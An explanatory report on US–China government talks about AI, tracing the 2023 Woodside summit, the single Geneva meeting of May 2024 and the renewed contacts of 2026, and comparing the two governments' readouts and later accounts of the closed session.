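# US–China Government Talks on AI: San Francisco, Geneva and After

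## How governments talk about AI, and what counts as a result

The United States and China have tried twice to hold regular government talks about artificial intelligence (AI). President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping began the first attempt when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but never held a second round. President Donald Trump and Xi began the second attempt in Beijing in May 2026, and delegations discussed AI again that September. The two countries have the largest AI companies and markets (China-US Focus, *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue*, 2024), so an arrangement without either one would miss much of the technology.

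At their summit in San Francisco, Biden and Xi ordered talks on AI, along with much else. Those talks held only one session, in Geneva. Explaining why the talks of the Biden years produced so little therefore means explaining that one meeting and why no other followed.

### Summits, official talks and unofficial talks

Official talks, which diplomats also call Track 1, are meetings between government representatives who act on instructions. *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), defines the term in the context of war, as formal discussions among high-level political and military leaders about cease-fires, treaties and similar matters. The US–China talks on AI have involved a more mixed group of diplomats, security officials and trade negotiators, but these delegates also state their governments' positions, and a promise they make on instructions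 is their government's promise.

A leaders' summit is official too, at the highest level. Presidents can settle matters that officials have no authority to settle, but they have very little time. Trump and Xi had about an hour when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and Trump's opening remarks alone covered the Strait of Hormuz, Iran, the trade balance and American farmers. That left too little time to work out how to test a dangerous AI system. On technical subjects, leaders mostly give their governments a mandate to talk, and perhaps specify the topics. Officials do the rest, as well as much of the work beforehand. China-US Focus described months of preparation before the commitment that Biden and Xi made in San Francisco.

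Ministers rank next, followed by the civil servants and specialists whose contacts diplomats call "technical-level". Specialists can discuss details that a president never will, but they can make only the concessions their government has already approved.

Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scholars, former officials or companies who cannot commit their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join them. Those officials take part in an unofficial capacity, as USIP explains, so Track 1.5 talks cannot bind a government either. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, also describes both kinds as having less authority than negotiations between governments.

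The lack of instructions also makes these meetings useful. Participants can suggest an idea without committing their government to it, and the same group can keep meeting for years while official relations worsen and recover. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began such an exchange on AI in October 2019, four years before San Francisco, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The exchange has produced a shared glossary of AI terms, among other things. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that joint research on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration while cooperation on policy broke down.

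Ideas from unofficial (Track 2) talks do reach official (Track 1) talks. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began in Track 2 and ended in Track 1. USIP recommends that unofficial groups plan how to pass on their ideas, for instance through confidential memos to the official negotiators, though someone in government still has to take them up. In June 2024 China-US Focus expected the most productive talks on AI and military security to remain unofficial, because experts had already clarified terms together and simulated conflicts involving AI. Unofficial talks may well be the most productive way to build understanding, but they cannot create obligations, since a text agreed between two groups of professors doesn't bind any army or ministry.

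### Readouts and joint statements

Official talks are usually private, and the public learns about them mainly from what the governments choose to publish. A readout is one government's own account of a meeting. That government decides what to include and what to put first, without needing the other's approval. A joint statement is a text that both governments have approved word for word and agreed to publish.

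Two governments can describe the same meeting very differently. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (2026) compares it with the Chinese account. The White House mentioned American concerns over rare earths, a group of metals that industry needs and China supplies, but China's main diplomatic readout did not name them. On Iran, the White House reported an agreement that Tehran cannot have a nuclear weapon. The Chinese account instead covered dialogue, a ceasefire and China's part in promoting peace talks.

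Two readouts can differ without either government having lied. Still, it is safer to treat a point that appears in only one readout as that government's claim until the other confirms it. A point that appears in both is probably common ground. For instance, the newsletter AI Safety in China noted at the time that both governments' readouts of the San Francisco summit mentioned AI, so there is little doubt that Biden and Xi discussed it. Omission is weaker evidence, because a government may leave out an agreed point that would embarrass it at home.

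The Geneva talks ended with two readouts and no joint statement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. This suggests that the delegations either had no text that both wanted to publish or never tried to write one. They may still have agreed on some points, since governments can make the same point in separate readouts.

### Kinds of result, from weakest to strongest

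Both governments can call nearly any meeting constructive. A concrete result is something that outlasts the meeting, such as a commitment, a working channel, a procedure or a means of checking. The order below reflects how much one side can count on the other because of what they agreed. It does not reflect importance, since a loose principle about nuclear weapons may matter more than an exact procedure for soybeans. Governments do not have to follow the order step by step.

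An exchange of views is the lowest level of result. Each side states its position and hears the other's, without agreeing to anything. In Beijing in May 2026, for example, Xi told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue in US–China relations and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict. Liu observes that the White House fact sheet left Taiwan out. The public record shows no new commitment by either government on the issue.

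A government that departs from a principle it has stated can expect others to quote its words back to it. But two governments can mean different things by the same words. In Beijing, both governments used the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In Washington, according to Liu, strategic stability tends to mean lowering the risks between rivals. Chinese officials mean much more by it, including respect for China's "core interests", one of which is Taiwan. A principle counts as a concrete result only if it commits a government to conduct that an outsider could recognise.

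A working channel gives the two sides a standing way to reach each other. The Board of Trade, a forum for bargaining over goods that neither side regards as sensitive, came out of the same summit, and the White House called it and a sister board on investment the cornerstone of the agreement. Liu thinks this emphasis is sensible because aircraft and farm orders come and go, while a standing body lets the two governments bargain repeatedly. But a channel can take months to start working after it is announced. The White House reported that the board began operating in the week of the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese Commerce Ministry, which Ng cites, dated the inaugural meeting to 13 November, by video. On the Chinese dating, half a year passed between the agreement and the first meeting, even though both sides wanted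 deals on the subject. A channel may also be of little help in a crisis, and China-US Focus doubted the value of a hotline for AI incidents because of the problems with earlier US–China crisis lines.

An agreed procedure specifies in advance who must share what information, with whom and when. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any strategic ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. An officer who detected a launch could then check it against the notices. If the two countries had only had a telephone line, the officer would have had to decide whom to call and what to ask.

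The strongest kind of result is a commitment that the other side can verify. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each let the other's inspectors in to check that it had done so. Verification did not make the treaty permanent, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

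A promise with a number attached can still be hard to verify. The White House announced in May 2026 that China would buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year from 2026 to 2028, which anyone with customs figures should be able to check. But Liu points out that buyers can delay purchases, reclassify them or route them through commercial firms. China's commerce ministry also gave no timelines, values or volumes for many of the summit's arrangements. If only one government has published a target, the other can dispute that it missed it. China-US Focus foresaw a similar difficulty for AI, where even matching statements by the two governments would still be hard to verify and enforce.

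### Frontier models as danger and as power

Presidents became involved in this subject because of frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In May 2026 the obvious examples were Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from its rival OpenAI. Both had by then found security flaws that human experts had missed for decades, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The ability to find flaws helps both defenders who want to fix them and attackers who want to exploit them, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks at scale. Chinese models would probably soon have comparable abilities and pose comparable risks, according to the article. In a November 2025 white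 paper on arms control, summarised by AI Safety in China, the Chinese government described the dangers of combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and weapons uses) as "increasingly prominent".

The same AI models could strengthen a country both commercially and militarily, and neither government wants to come second. In a Fox News interview after the Beijing summit, reproduced by Geopolitechs, Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that guardrails were hard to agree on between competitors. Washington's limits on selling advanced chips to China are part of the same contest. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai thinks that the harder each side seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become, unless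 they adopt shared guardrails. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two countries would go on competing but had to work together on the risks. All the meetings since 2023 have faced the question of whether governments can do both in the same talks.

### The official meetings

The table lists the two presidents' meetings and the sessions with known dates at which lower-level delegations discussed AI. The September 2026 session in New York was formally part of the trade consultations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China's commerce ministry counted it as the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). For the three-day Washington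 summit that followed, the table gives the day Trump and Xi were in the Oval Office, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Some contacts have no row in the table. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke on 10 November 2026 of technical-level conversations about AI but gave no dates for them, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to a new series of talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and China calls the China–US AI Dialogue. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that it was to meet by November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said only that the next session was set for that month.

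| Date | Place | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Near San Francisco | Leaders (Biden and Xi) |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Leaders (Biden and Xi) |
| 30 October 2025 | Busan | Leaders (Trump and Xi) |
| 14–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Leaders (Trump and Xi) |
| About 20 September 2026 | New York | Ministers |
| 24 September 2026 | Washington | Leaders (Trump and Xi) |
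| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Leaders (Trump and Xi) |

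## The San Francisco summit of November 2023 and the road to Geneva

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, about 40 kilometres south of San Francisco. Both were in the area for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They had not spoken for a year, and their governments had spent much of that time restoring ordinary diplomacy, which helps explain why a modest promise about AI counted as progress.

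### How AI reached the agenda

China had suspended military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. According to the Pentagon, China then "refused, cancelled, or ignored" a series of senior-level dialogues (cited in Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023, *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*). In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. A US official later recalled that it had been hard to reach senior people in Beijing during that episode.

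That official was speaking six days before the summit, in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023). By then visits had resumed. Over eight months Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had met Wang Yi, China's foreign minister and top diplomat, three times, and the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce had all gone to Beijing. The United States had also updated its export controls on semiconductors that year. The officials on the call told reporters not to expect a long list of outcomes. Asked whether fentanyl, AI and Americans detained in China would come up, one of them said only that it was possible.

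Officials probably knew more than that, given the months of preparation that China-US Focus described, and both governments had been working on AI policy that autumn. In October Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international rules, and Biden signed a long executive order on AI. On 1 November, two weeks before Woodside, both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. The 28 countries that signed it, along with the European Union, recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether by accident or by design. They agreed to study the risks together, but the declaration was not binding.

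Some prominent people outside government were also pressing for talks. That October, Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state who had prepared the American opening to China in the 1970s, and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* that drew on the history of nuclear arms control to urge the two countries to begin talking about limits on AI. Kissinger had met Xi in Beijing in July, so he had access to China's leadership too. It is hard to tell how much he influenced the decision to hold talks, because neither government mentioned him in its account of the summit.

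Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) that he had heard Washington had proposed talks on military AI at various points and "had gotten burned". American diplomats felt that the Chinese side was not engaging seriously. By November 2023, however, Beijing had accepted working groups as a format for other subjects, and the two governments had recently set them up for economic and financial issues.

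### The pledge that newspapers expected

On the Saturday before the summit, the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, published *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*. The article, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources and reported that the presidents would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, such as drones, and out of the control and deployment of nuclear warheads.

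Other observers doubted almost at once that there would be a pledge. In *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations* (2023), Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, said he would be "shocked" by one. He had heard that the two sides might agree on a working group. Matt Murray, the State Department's senior official for APEC, did not expect an agreement on AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023). Semafor reported the day before the summit that the likely result was a channel for talks, which proved correct.

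The presidents made no pledge. Neither government's readout mentions autonomous weapons or connects AI with nuclear weapons, nor did Biden when he described the results to the press. The *New York Times*, as quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, reported that the two sides had not set up formal discussions on AI in nuclear command. Biden's aides said instead that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang about it. A year later in Lima, the presidents issued a statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which Sullivan called the first by the two countries, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

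Several American experts considered the nuclear pledge the easiest one available. Joe Wang, a former State Department and White House official, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" not to let AI control nuclear weapons. *Too Much Too Soon* suggests some reasons why China nevertheless held back. The two governments had barely discussed military AI. The United States had also already committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would have given up nothing new in a deal. Chinese officials may have valued the offer less for that reason, or simply because it came from a rival.

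These reasons are guesses about Chinese thinking, but China was not alone in its caution. In February 2023 the United States had published a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, a voluntary set of principles for other countries to endorse. The declaration, which China had not joined, at first included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but American officials had removed that promise by November. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, said they did not want it to become a "stumbling block" for countries that might otherwise endorse the text.

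A pledge on drones would have been harder still. Both armed forces already used autonomous systems, and Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Semafor he doubted that either would give them up just because AI was steering them. The two governments also defined autonomous weapons differently. Breaking Defense pointed out that China tended to count a weapon as autonomous only if nobody could oversee it or switch it off once it was running. China could have signed a ban that used this definition and still built nearly everything a modern army would want.

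### What each government promised

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) devotes one sentence to AI, reporting that both leaders agreed their governments should hold talks to reduce the dangers of advanced AI and make the technology safer. Biden described the plan more loosely in *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California* (2023), where he listed AI third, after fentanyl and military contacts, and said the two countries would "get our experts together" to discuss risk and safety.

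The Chinese government wrote about AI more often and never described it as a danger. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), Xi names AI and climate change as emerging fields in which the two countries have common interests. The presidents also agree to strengthen "dialogue and cooperation" in several areas, including government talks on AI. Wang Yi gave reporters a longer list of more than 20 results, which the ministry published as *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023). He put the AI talks under global governance, next to climate, and listed military communication and counternarcotics under a separate heading for military, security and law enforcement.

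Both governments confirmed that there would be official (Track 1) talks on AI. Only the American side said that the talks would be about risk, even though China had accepted that subject at Bletchley two weeks earlier. This left each government room to bring its own topic. Xi already had one, having told Biden that American export controls and sanctions hurt China's legitimate interests and denied its people their right to development. According to the White House readout, Biden answered that the United States would continue to prevent advanced technology from being used against its security. Bishop had heard before the summit that Beijing wanted an AI working group partly to complain about these controls.

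Neither government gave a date or agenda for the talks, or said which agency would lead them or how senior the attendees would be. Biden came closest to describing the delegations when he used the word "experts". The White House ended its readout with a list of continuing working-level consultations, which included maritime affairs, agriculture and disability issues but not AI.

The lack of a lead agency mattered most on the Chinese side. In Huang and colleagues' commentary, written the day after the summit, Sheehan explained that Chinese ministries were pushing different approaches to AI and that the leadership had sent mixed signals about who would speak for China abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China wrote most of the domestic rules and was the lead author of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, yet the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to Bletchley. American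 officials preparing for the talks could not tell whether they would face internet regulators or science administrators, who have different expertise and concerns. Sheehan also advised Washington to start by comparing safety practices and leave binding agreements for later, because each country's own regulations would do more to change how companies build AI.

### Three promises at different speeds

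The AI promise was much less developed than the other two results Biden had announced, as their later progress shows. The White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) describes where all three stood in late January. The table shows the number of days from the summit to the first meeting resulting from each promise.

| Promise | What the two governments had to build on | First meeting | Days after the summit |
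|---|---|---|---|
| Military communication | Channels that China had suspended in 2022 | 21 December 2023, the two top generals, by video | 36 |
| Fentanyl | Earlier cooperation, then on hold | 30 January 2024, launch of a working group | 76 |
| AI | No government channel on the subject | 14 May 2024, Geneva | 181 |

The military channels came back fastest because they already existed and resuming them took little more than a decision in Beijing. Huang and colleagues observed that none of them was new, and that Beijing had long cut them off in protest and then offered their return as a concession. Defence officials met at the Pentagon in early January, and by late April the two countries had also held talks on safety at sea and in the air, and their defence ministers had spoken by video. However, Isaac Kardon, who wrote the military part of the commentary, thought the restored channels would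 remove only a small part of the danger in the western Pacific, and doubted that the Chinese military would answer calls in a crisis.

China acted on fentanyl at once. Around the time of the summit, its government sent the chemical industry a notice warning of criminal liability for trafficking in precursors, the ingredients of the drug. An American official said that by January China had shut down a number of companies and some US airports were seizing fewer precursors of Chinese origin. The administration had an interest in defending the deal, but customs officers can at least count seizures.

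The two governments could not fulfill the promise to hold talks on AI by reopening a suspended channel, and neither could take a comparable step while it waited. They first had to decide what the talks would cover and who would attend. Six months was a long time for that, but it doesn't prove that either side was stalling. The delay was still a drawback because it left less than six months between the Geneva meeting and the American presidential election.

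### Six months of preparation

Sullivan and Wang discussed AI in Bangkok during some twelve hours of meetings on 26 and 27 January 2024. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) reports that they discussed next steps towards a dialogue on AI in the spring, and an official acknowledged to reporters that there was no date yet. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) lists a firmer commitment to hold the "first meeting" of an intergovernmental "dialogue mechanism" that spring, which suggests that China expected a series. The ministry separately reported an agreement to discuss further the boundary between national security and economic activity, which for Beijing includes the question of chips.

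On 16 February Secretary of State Antony Blinken met Wang at the Munich Security Conference. The U.S. State Department (2024) named counternarcotics and military communication as examples of the Woodside promises the two sides should keep carrying out. It did not announce a date for the AI talks.

In March the two countries joined more than 120 others at the United Nations in backing a resolution that called for safeguards on AI. Biden and Xi spoke by telephone on 2 April, a call that Sullivan and Wang had agreed in Bangkok to arrange. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Call with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the presidents "reviewed and encouraged progress" on their Woodside promises, including "talks to address AI-related risks". The call renewed the mandate for the talks without adding to it. The Los Angeles Times' *Biden and Xi discuss Taiwan, AI and fentanyl*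 (2024) reported that day that the talks would take place in the coming weeks.

Blinken and Wang confirmed this in Beijing on 26 April. Blinken told reporters that the first talks would be held "in the coming weeks" and that each side would share its views on the risks of advanced AI and how to manage them, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue 'in the coming weeks'*. The Chinese side included an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in what it called a five-point consensus, according to Our Today's *China, U.S. reach five-point consensus during diplomatic meeting*. The two governments had still not published a joint agenda.

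On the eve of the session, a senior American official said that its purpose was to exchange views and that the delegates would not seek "any particular deliverables", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The official expected the results to inform later rounds. China dealt with the question of its lead agency by sending a broad delegation. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) records that the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology took part alongside the Foreign Ministry.

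## The Geneva meeting of May 2024

The delegations, each with about nine officials, talked for seven hours at a Geneva hotel on Tuesday 14 May 2024 (Bloomberg, *Seven hours in Geneva hotel highlights US-China struggle on AI*, also carried by The Japan Times, 2024). The session was closed to the press, so the public knows about it from an American briefing four days earlier, the readouts both governments published on 15 May, and people who have since talked to journalists.

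Nobody explained why the meeting was held in Geneva. On the day of the talks, the Associated Press found no clear reason beyond the city's long history of hosting diplomats and United Nations agencies.

### Chairs and agencies

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American side. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff in the White House. Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, chaired for China. The White House named only the American chairs in its readout, so Yang's name comes from the Chinese text, which Geopolitechs published in the original and in translation.

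The two governments agree about which agencies attended. On the American side these were the White House (the Chinese text specifies the NSC), the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. Both readouts list six Chinese bodies:

- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy
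- the Cyberspace Administration of China
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body that coordinates foreign policy

Neither list includes a defence ministry.

Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that the Foreign Ministry and the NDRC would lead the Chinese delegation together (Axios, *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China*, 2024; Martina and Hunnicutt, Reuters, 2024). The Chinese readout, however, names only Yang as Chinese chair and lists the NDRC among the participating agencies. Beijing may have changed its plan, or the Americans may have misunderstood it. Either way, a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States led the Chinese side, rather than an economic planner or a technology official.

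Manoj Harjani called the talks "mid-level" in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. That seems more accurate than "high-level", the term newspapers tended to use. The chairs ran departments or offices, and each was several layers of officials below their president.

### What American officials ruled out beforehand

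On Friday 10 May, senior American officials briefed reporters by telephone on condition of anonymity. They said the talks would concentrate on risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems". *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024) reported that the two sides would discuss how each defined "risk" and "safety", describe their domestic approaches and exchange views on international governance. According to the Associated Press, the Americans planned to describe their requirements for safety tests and the voluntary commitments they had obtained from leading AI companies. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reported that the delegates would also discuss the role of AI in military and national security affairs.

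Han and Axios both reported that US officials did not expect a joint statement. Washington had not planned to produce one, so the two separate readouts were not a sign that drafting had broken down at the meeting. The officials did not say whether China had wanted a joint text.

The officials were firmer about two other limits. They said the talks would not promote technical collaboration or joint research on frontier models, and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". The second limit covered export controls on chips, so the Americans had ruled out negotiating over Beijing's main complaint four days before the delegations met. Nextgov, Axios and Martina and Hunnicutt all reported these remarks from the same briefing, so their agreement confirms what the officials said, not how the delegation behaved.

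The State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match the American promise to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control. When a reporter asked whether this would be a priority in Geneva, an official said that the delegates would discuss "the full range of risks" and that he would not prejudge any specifics. Another official told reporters that election interference linked to China was not formally on the agenda but might come up.

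The Americans had complaints of their own. One official said that China was rapidly deploying AI in civilian, military and security work, often in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies, and that the talks would allow Washington to say so directly. A second official said the two countries were competing to write the rules for AI while looking for some that everyone could accept. NY1 (2024) quoted one of them as saying that "intense competition requires intense diplomacy".

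In a blander formal announcement on 13 May, the White House (2024) said that the two governments would exchange views on how they understood and sought to address the risks of advanced AI systems. The meeting could hardly fail to meet that aim, because the delegates only had to talk.

### Two readouts of the same day

Both governments published their accounts of the meeting on Wednesday 15 May. Adrienne Watson, the NSC's spokesperson, issued the American one, and Yang's department posted the Chinese one on its WeChat account. The table compares the two point by point.

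| Subject | White House readout | Chinese readout | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" | Both |
| Risks of AI | The sides exchanged perspectives on safety and risk management | The sides exchanged views on risks and recognised that AI brings both opportunities and risks | Both |
| Benefits of AI | The US stressed sustainable development, for rich and poor countries alike | Each side described its measures to support economic and social development | Both |
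| What AI should be | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | Beneficial, safe and fair | Both, though only "safe" is common to the two lists |
| Global governance | The US wants to keep building a global consensus on safe AI | China wants a global framework and standards with broad consensus | Both, in different terms |
| The San Francisco mandate | The leaders affirmed the need for experts to address the risks of advanced AI | Both sides will keep implementing the leaders' "important consensus" | Both |
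| Role of the United Nations | Absent | The UN should be the main channel for governance | Chinese only |
| Misuse of AI | The US raised concerns about misuse, "including by the PRC" | Absent | American only |
| US restrictions on China | Absent | China protested against restrictions and pressure in AI | Chinese only |
| Further contact | The US affirmed the need for open lines of communication | China is willing to strengthen communication with other countries, including the US | Both |
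| A second meeting, with a date or a level | Absent | Absent | Neither |
| Nuclear weapons or other military uses | Absent | Absent | Neither |
| A commitment, a contact point or a procedure | Absent | Absent | Neither |

The two governments had already accepted most of the points in common at Bletchley in November 2023 or at the United Nations in March 2024, including that AI has both benefits and risks. The Chinese ministry spoke for both delegations on substance in only one sentence, which went no further than acknowledging these benefits and risks. The White House did not attribute any shared view to the two sides.

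Each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's. Keaten and Chan built their Associated Press story around this contrast. The omissions don't cast doubt on either complaint, since US officials had said beforehand that they would raise concerns about China's use of AI, and China had protested against export controls at every recent major meeting. Each side had an audience at home that wanted to hear that its diplomats had been tough, and neither gained anything by publicizing the other's complaint.

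The American complaint was vague. "Misuse" could mean surveillance, election interference, military work or theft of technology, and the word "including" implies that someone other than China was misusing AI too. An Associated Press report carried by The Independent noted that Watson did not explain either point. The reporters mentioned China's surveillance system, with its street cameras and its tracking of people through chat apps, but as their own background rather than as something Watson had cited. The complaint did not specify any change in conduct, so the Chinese delegates could listen to it without having to accept or reject anything.

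The Chinese complaint was vague in a different way, since the ministry did not mention chips. Harjani took the line to refer to export controls, which is surely right, although it could also cover the restrictions on AI software that Washington was then considering. English translations of the complaint varied. Geopolitechs translated the key words as "restrictions and pressure", while CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government posted on its English website, used "restrictions and repression". Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) used "suppression". All three translate the same four Chinese characters, so the differences are not evidence of how heated the exchange was.

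The two governments were closer on the United Nations than the table suggests, but they did not agree. The United States had led the General Assembly resolution on AI that March, and China had co-sponsored it. But China was also asking for the UN to be the main place for making rules. The White House wrote about building a global consensus but did not say where, which left room for smaller groups such as the Bletchley summit.

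Neither government promised that the delegations would meet again, though the Chinese text gave slightly more reason to expect it. The ministry called Geneva the "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue, as it had in January. The White House referred to "open lines of communication", which officials could maintain by telephone or on the margins of other meetings.

### What people said about the closed session

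The earliest inside account of the talks is also the friendliest. Bloomberg reported later that May that officials from each side had stressed a shared wish to prevent nightmare scenarios, such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer. Neither government's readout mentions nuclear weapons. Bloomberg also reported that the coffee machine at the venue broke down during the talks. A government would be unlikely to put such a trivial detail in a press statement, which suggests that the reporters had talked to someone who was there or who had heard about the day from an attendee.

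Other coverage in the first weeks added less new evidence than it seemed to. The Diplomat (2024) wrote that Beijing had voiced frustration over chip controls and that the Americans had reportedly expressed concern about China's potential misuse of AI. It based this on "initial statements", so it interprets the public record and does not independently confirm what was said.

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), published in the *Los Angeles Times* the week Trump visited Beijing, gives a much less favorable account of the meeting. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as "academic, almost theoretical" and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

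This is the best-sourced account of the session, because it rests on several people who were in the room. However, the famous phrase is the newspaper's paraphrase, not a quotation from a Chinese delegate. The four sources are anonymous and the article does not give their nationality, though they were probably Americans, since they describe the Americans' hopes and disappointment. Those high hopes are also hard to reconcile with the briefing of 10 May, when officials said they expected only an exchange of views. The officials may have lowered expectations in public while hoping for more in private, but the sources may also have remembered the meeting as a failure because the talks later went nowhere.

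Jake Sullivan supported part of this account on the record. He told the newspaper that Chinese officials had regarded American talk of extreme risks, such as misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) and loss of control, as "a bit abstract". He attributed this to a real difference in outlook, with American companies racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could perform any intellectual task a human can, and China more interested in spreading AI through its economy. Sullivan thought that Xi and Wang Yi had been sincere in authorising the talks but felt much less urgency than the Americans. He also thought that China naturally suspected a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

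Daniel Remler, who had led AI policy at the State Department, is one of the few named participants in the Geneva meeting to have discussed it publicly. He doubted that China was uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He argued that it had fallen behind in the race without choosing to, because Chinese engineers followed American AI closely and had complained in recent months of a lack of computing power. That is a fair point about 2026, but it is weak evidence of what the Chinese diplomats and ministry officials believed in May 2024, when most of them may not have thought much about runaway AI.

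*The Economist* went further in a May 2026 article, *MAD problem*. According to people "familiar with the talks", China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. If this is accurate, China did not merely complain about the controls but made lifting them a precondition for discussing safety. The sourcing is weaker than that of the *Los Angeles Times*, however, because the magazine did not say how many people it spoke to, and they may not have attended the talks. The claim also fits poorly with the rest of the record. The meeting lasted seven hours, which is a long time if one side was refusing to discuss the agreed subject. Both governments reported an exchange of views on risk, and the White House called the discussion constructive the next day, although it had good reason to expose a Chinese refusal.

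Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment gave a similar but milder version the same month in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. He wrote that the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Singer organises unofficial (Track 2) talks between American and Chinese AI experts and so probably knows people from both delegations, but he named no source. The three accounts appeared within weeks of one another, while Washington was discussing whether to talk to China again, and they may well rely on some of the same people.

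Seth Center, who co-led the American team, said on the record that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" did not suit an issue as new and fluid as AI. His remark appears in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an article that ChinaTechNews republished in September 2026, apparently from *The Economist*. Other American veterans of the talks complained in the same article that Chinese participants repeated prepared talking points instead of negotiating. The article adds that the 2024 talks failed partly because the Americans wanted to focus on technical matters and the Chinese wanted a broader discussion.

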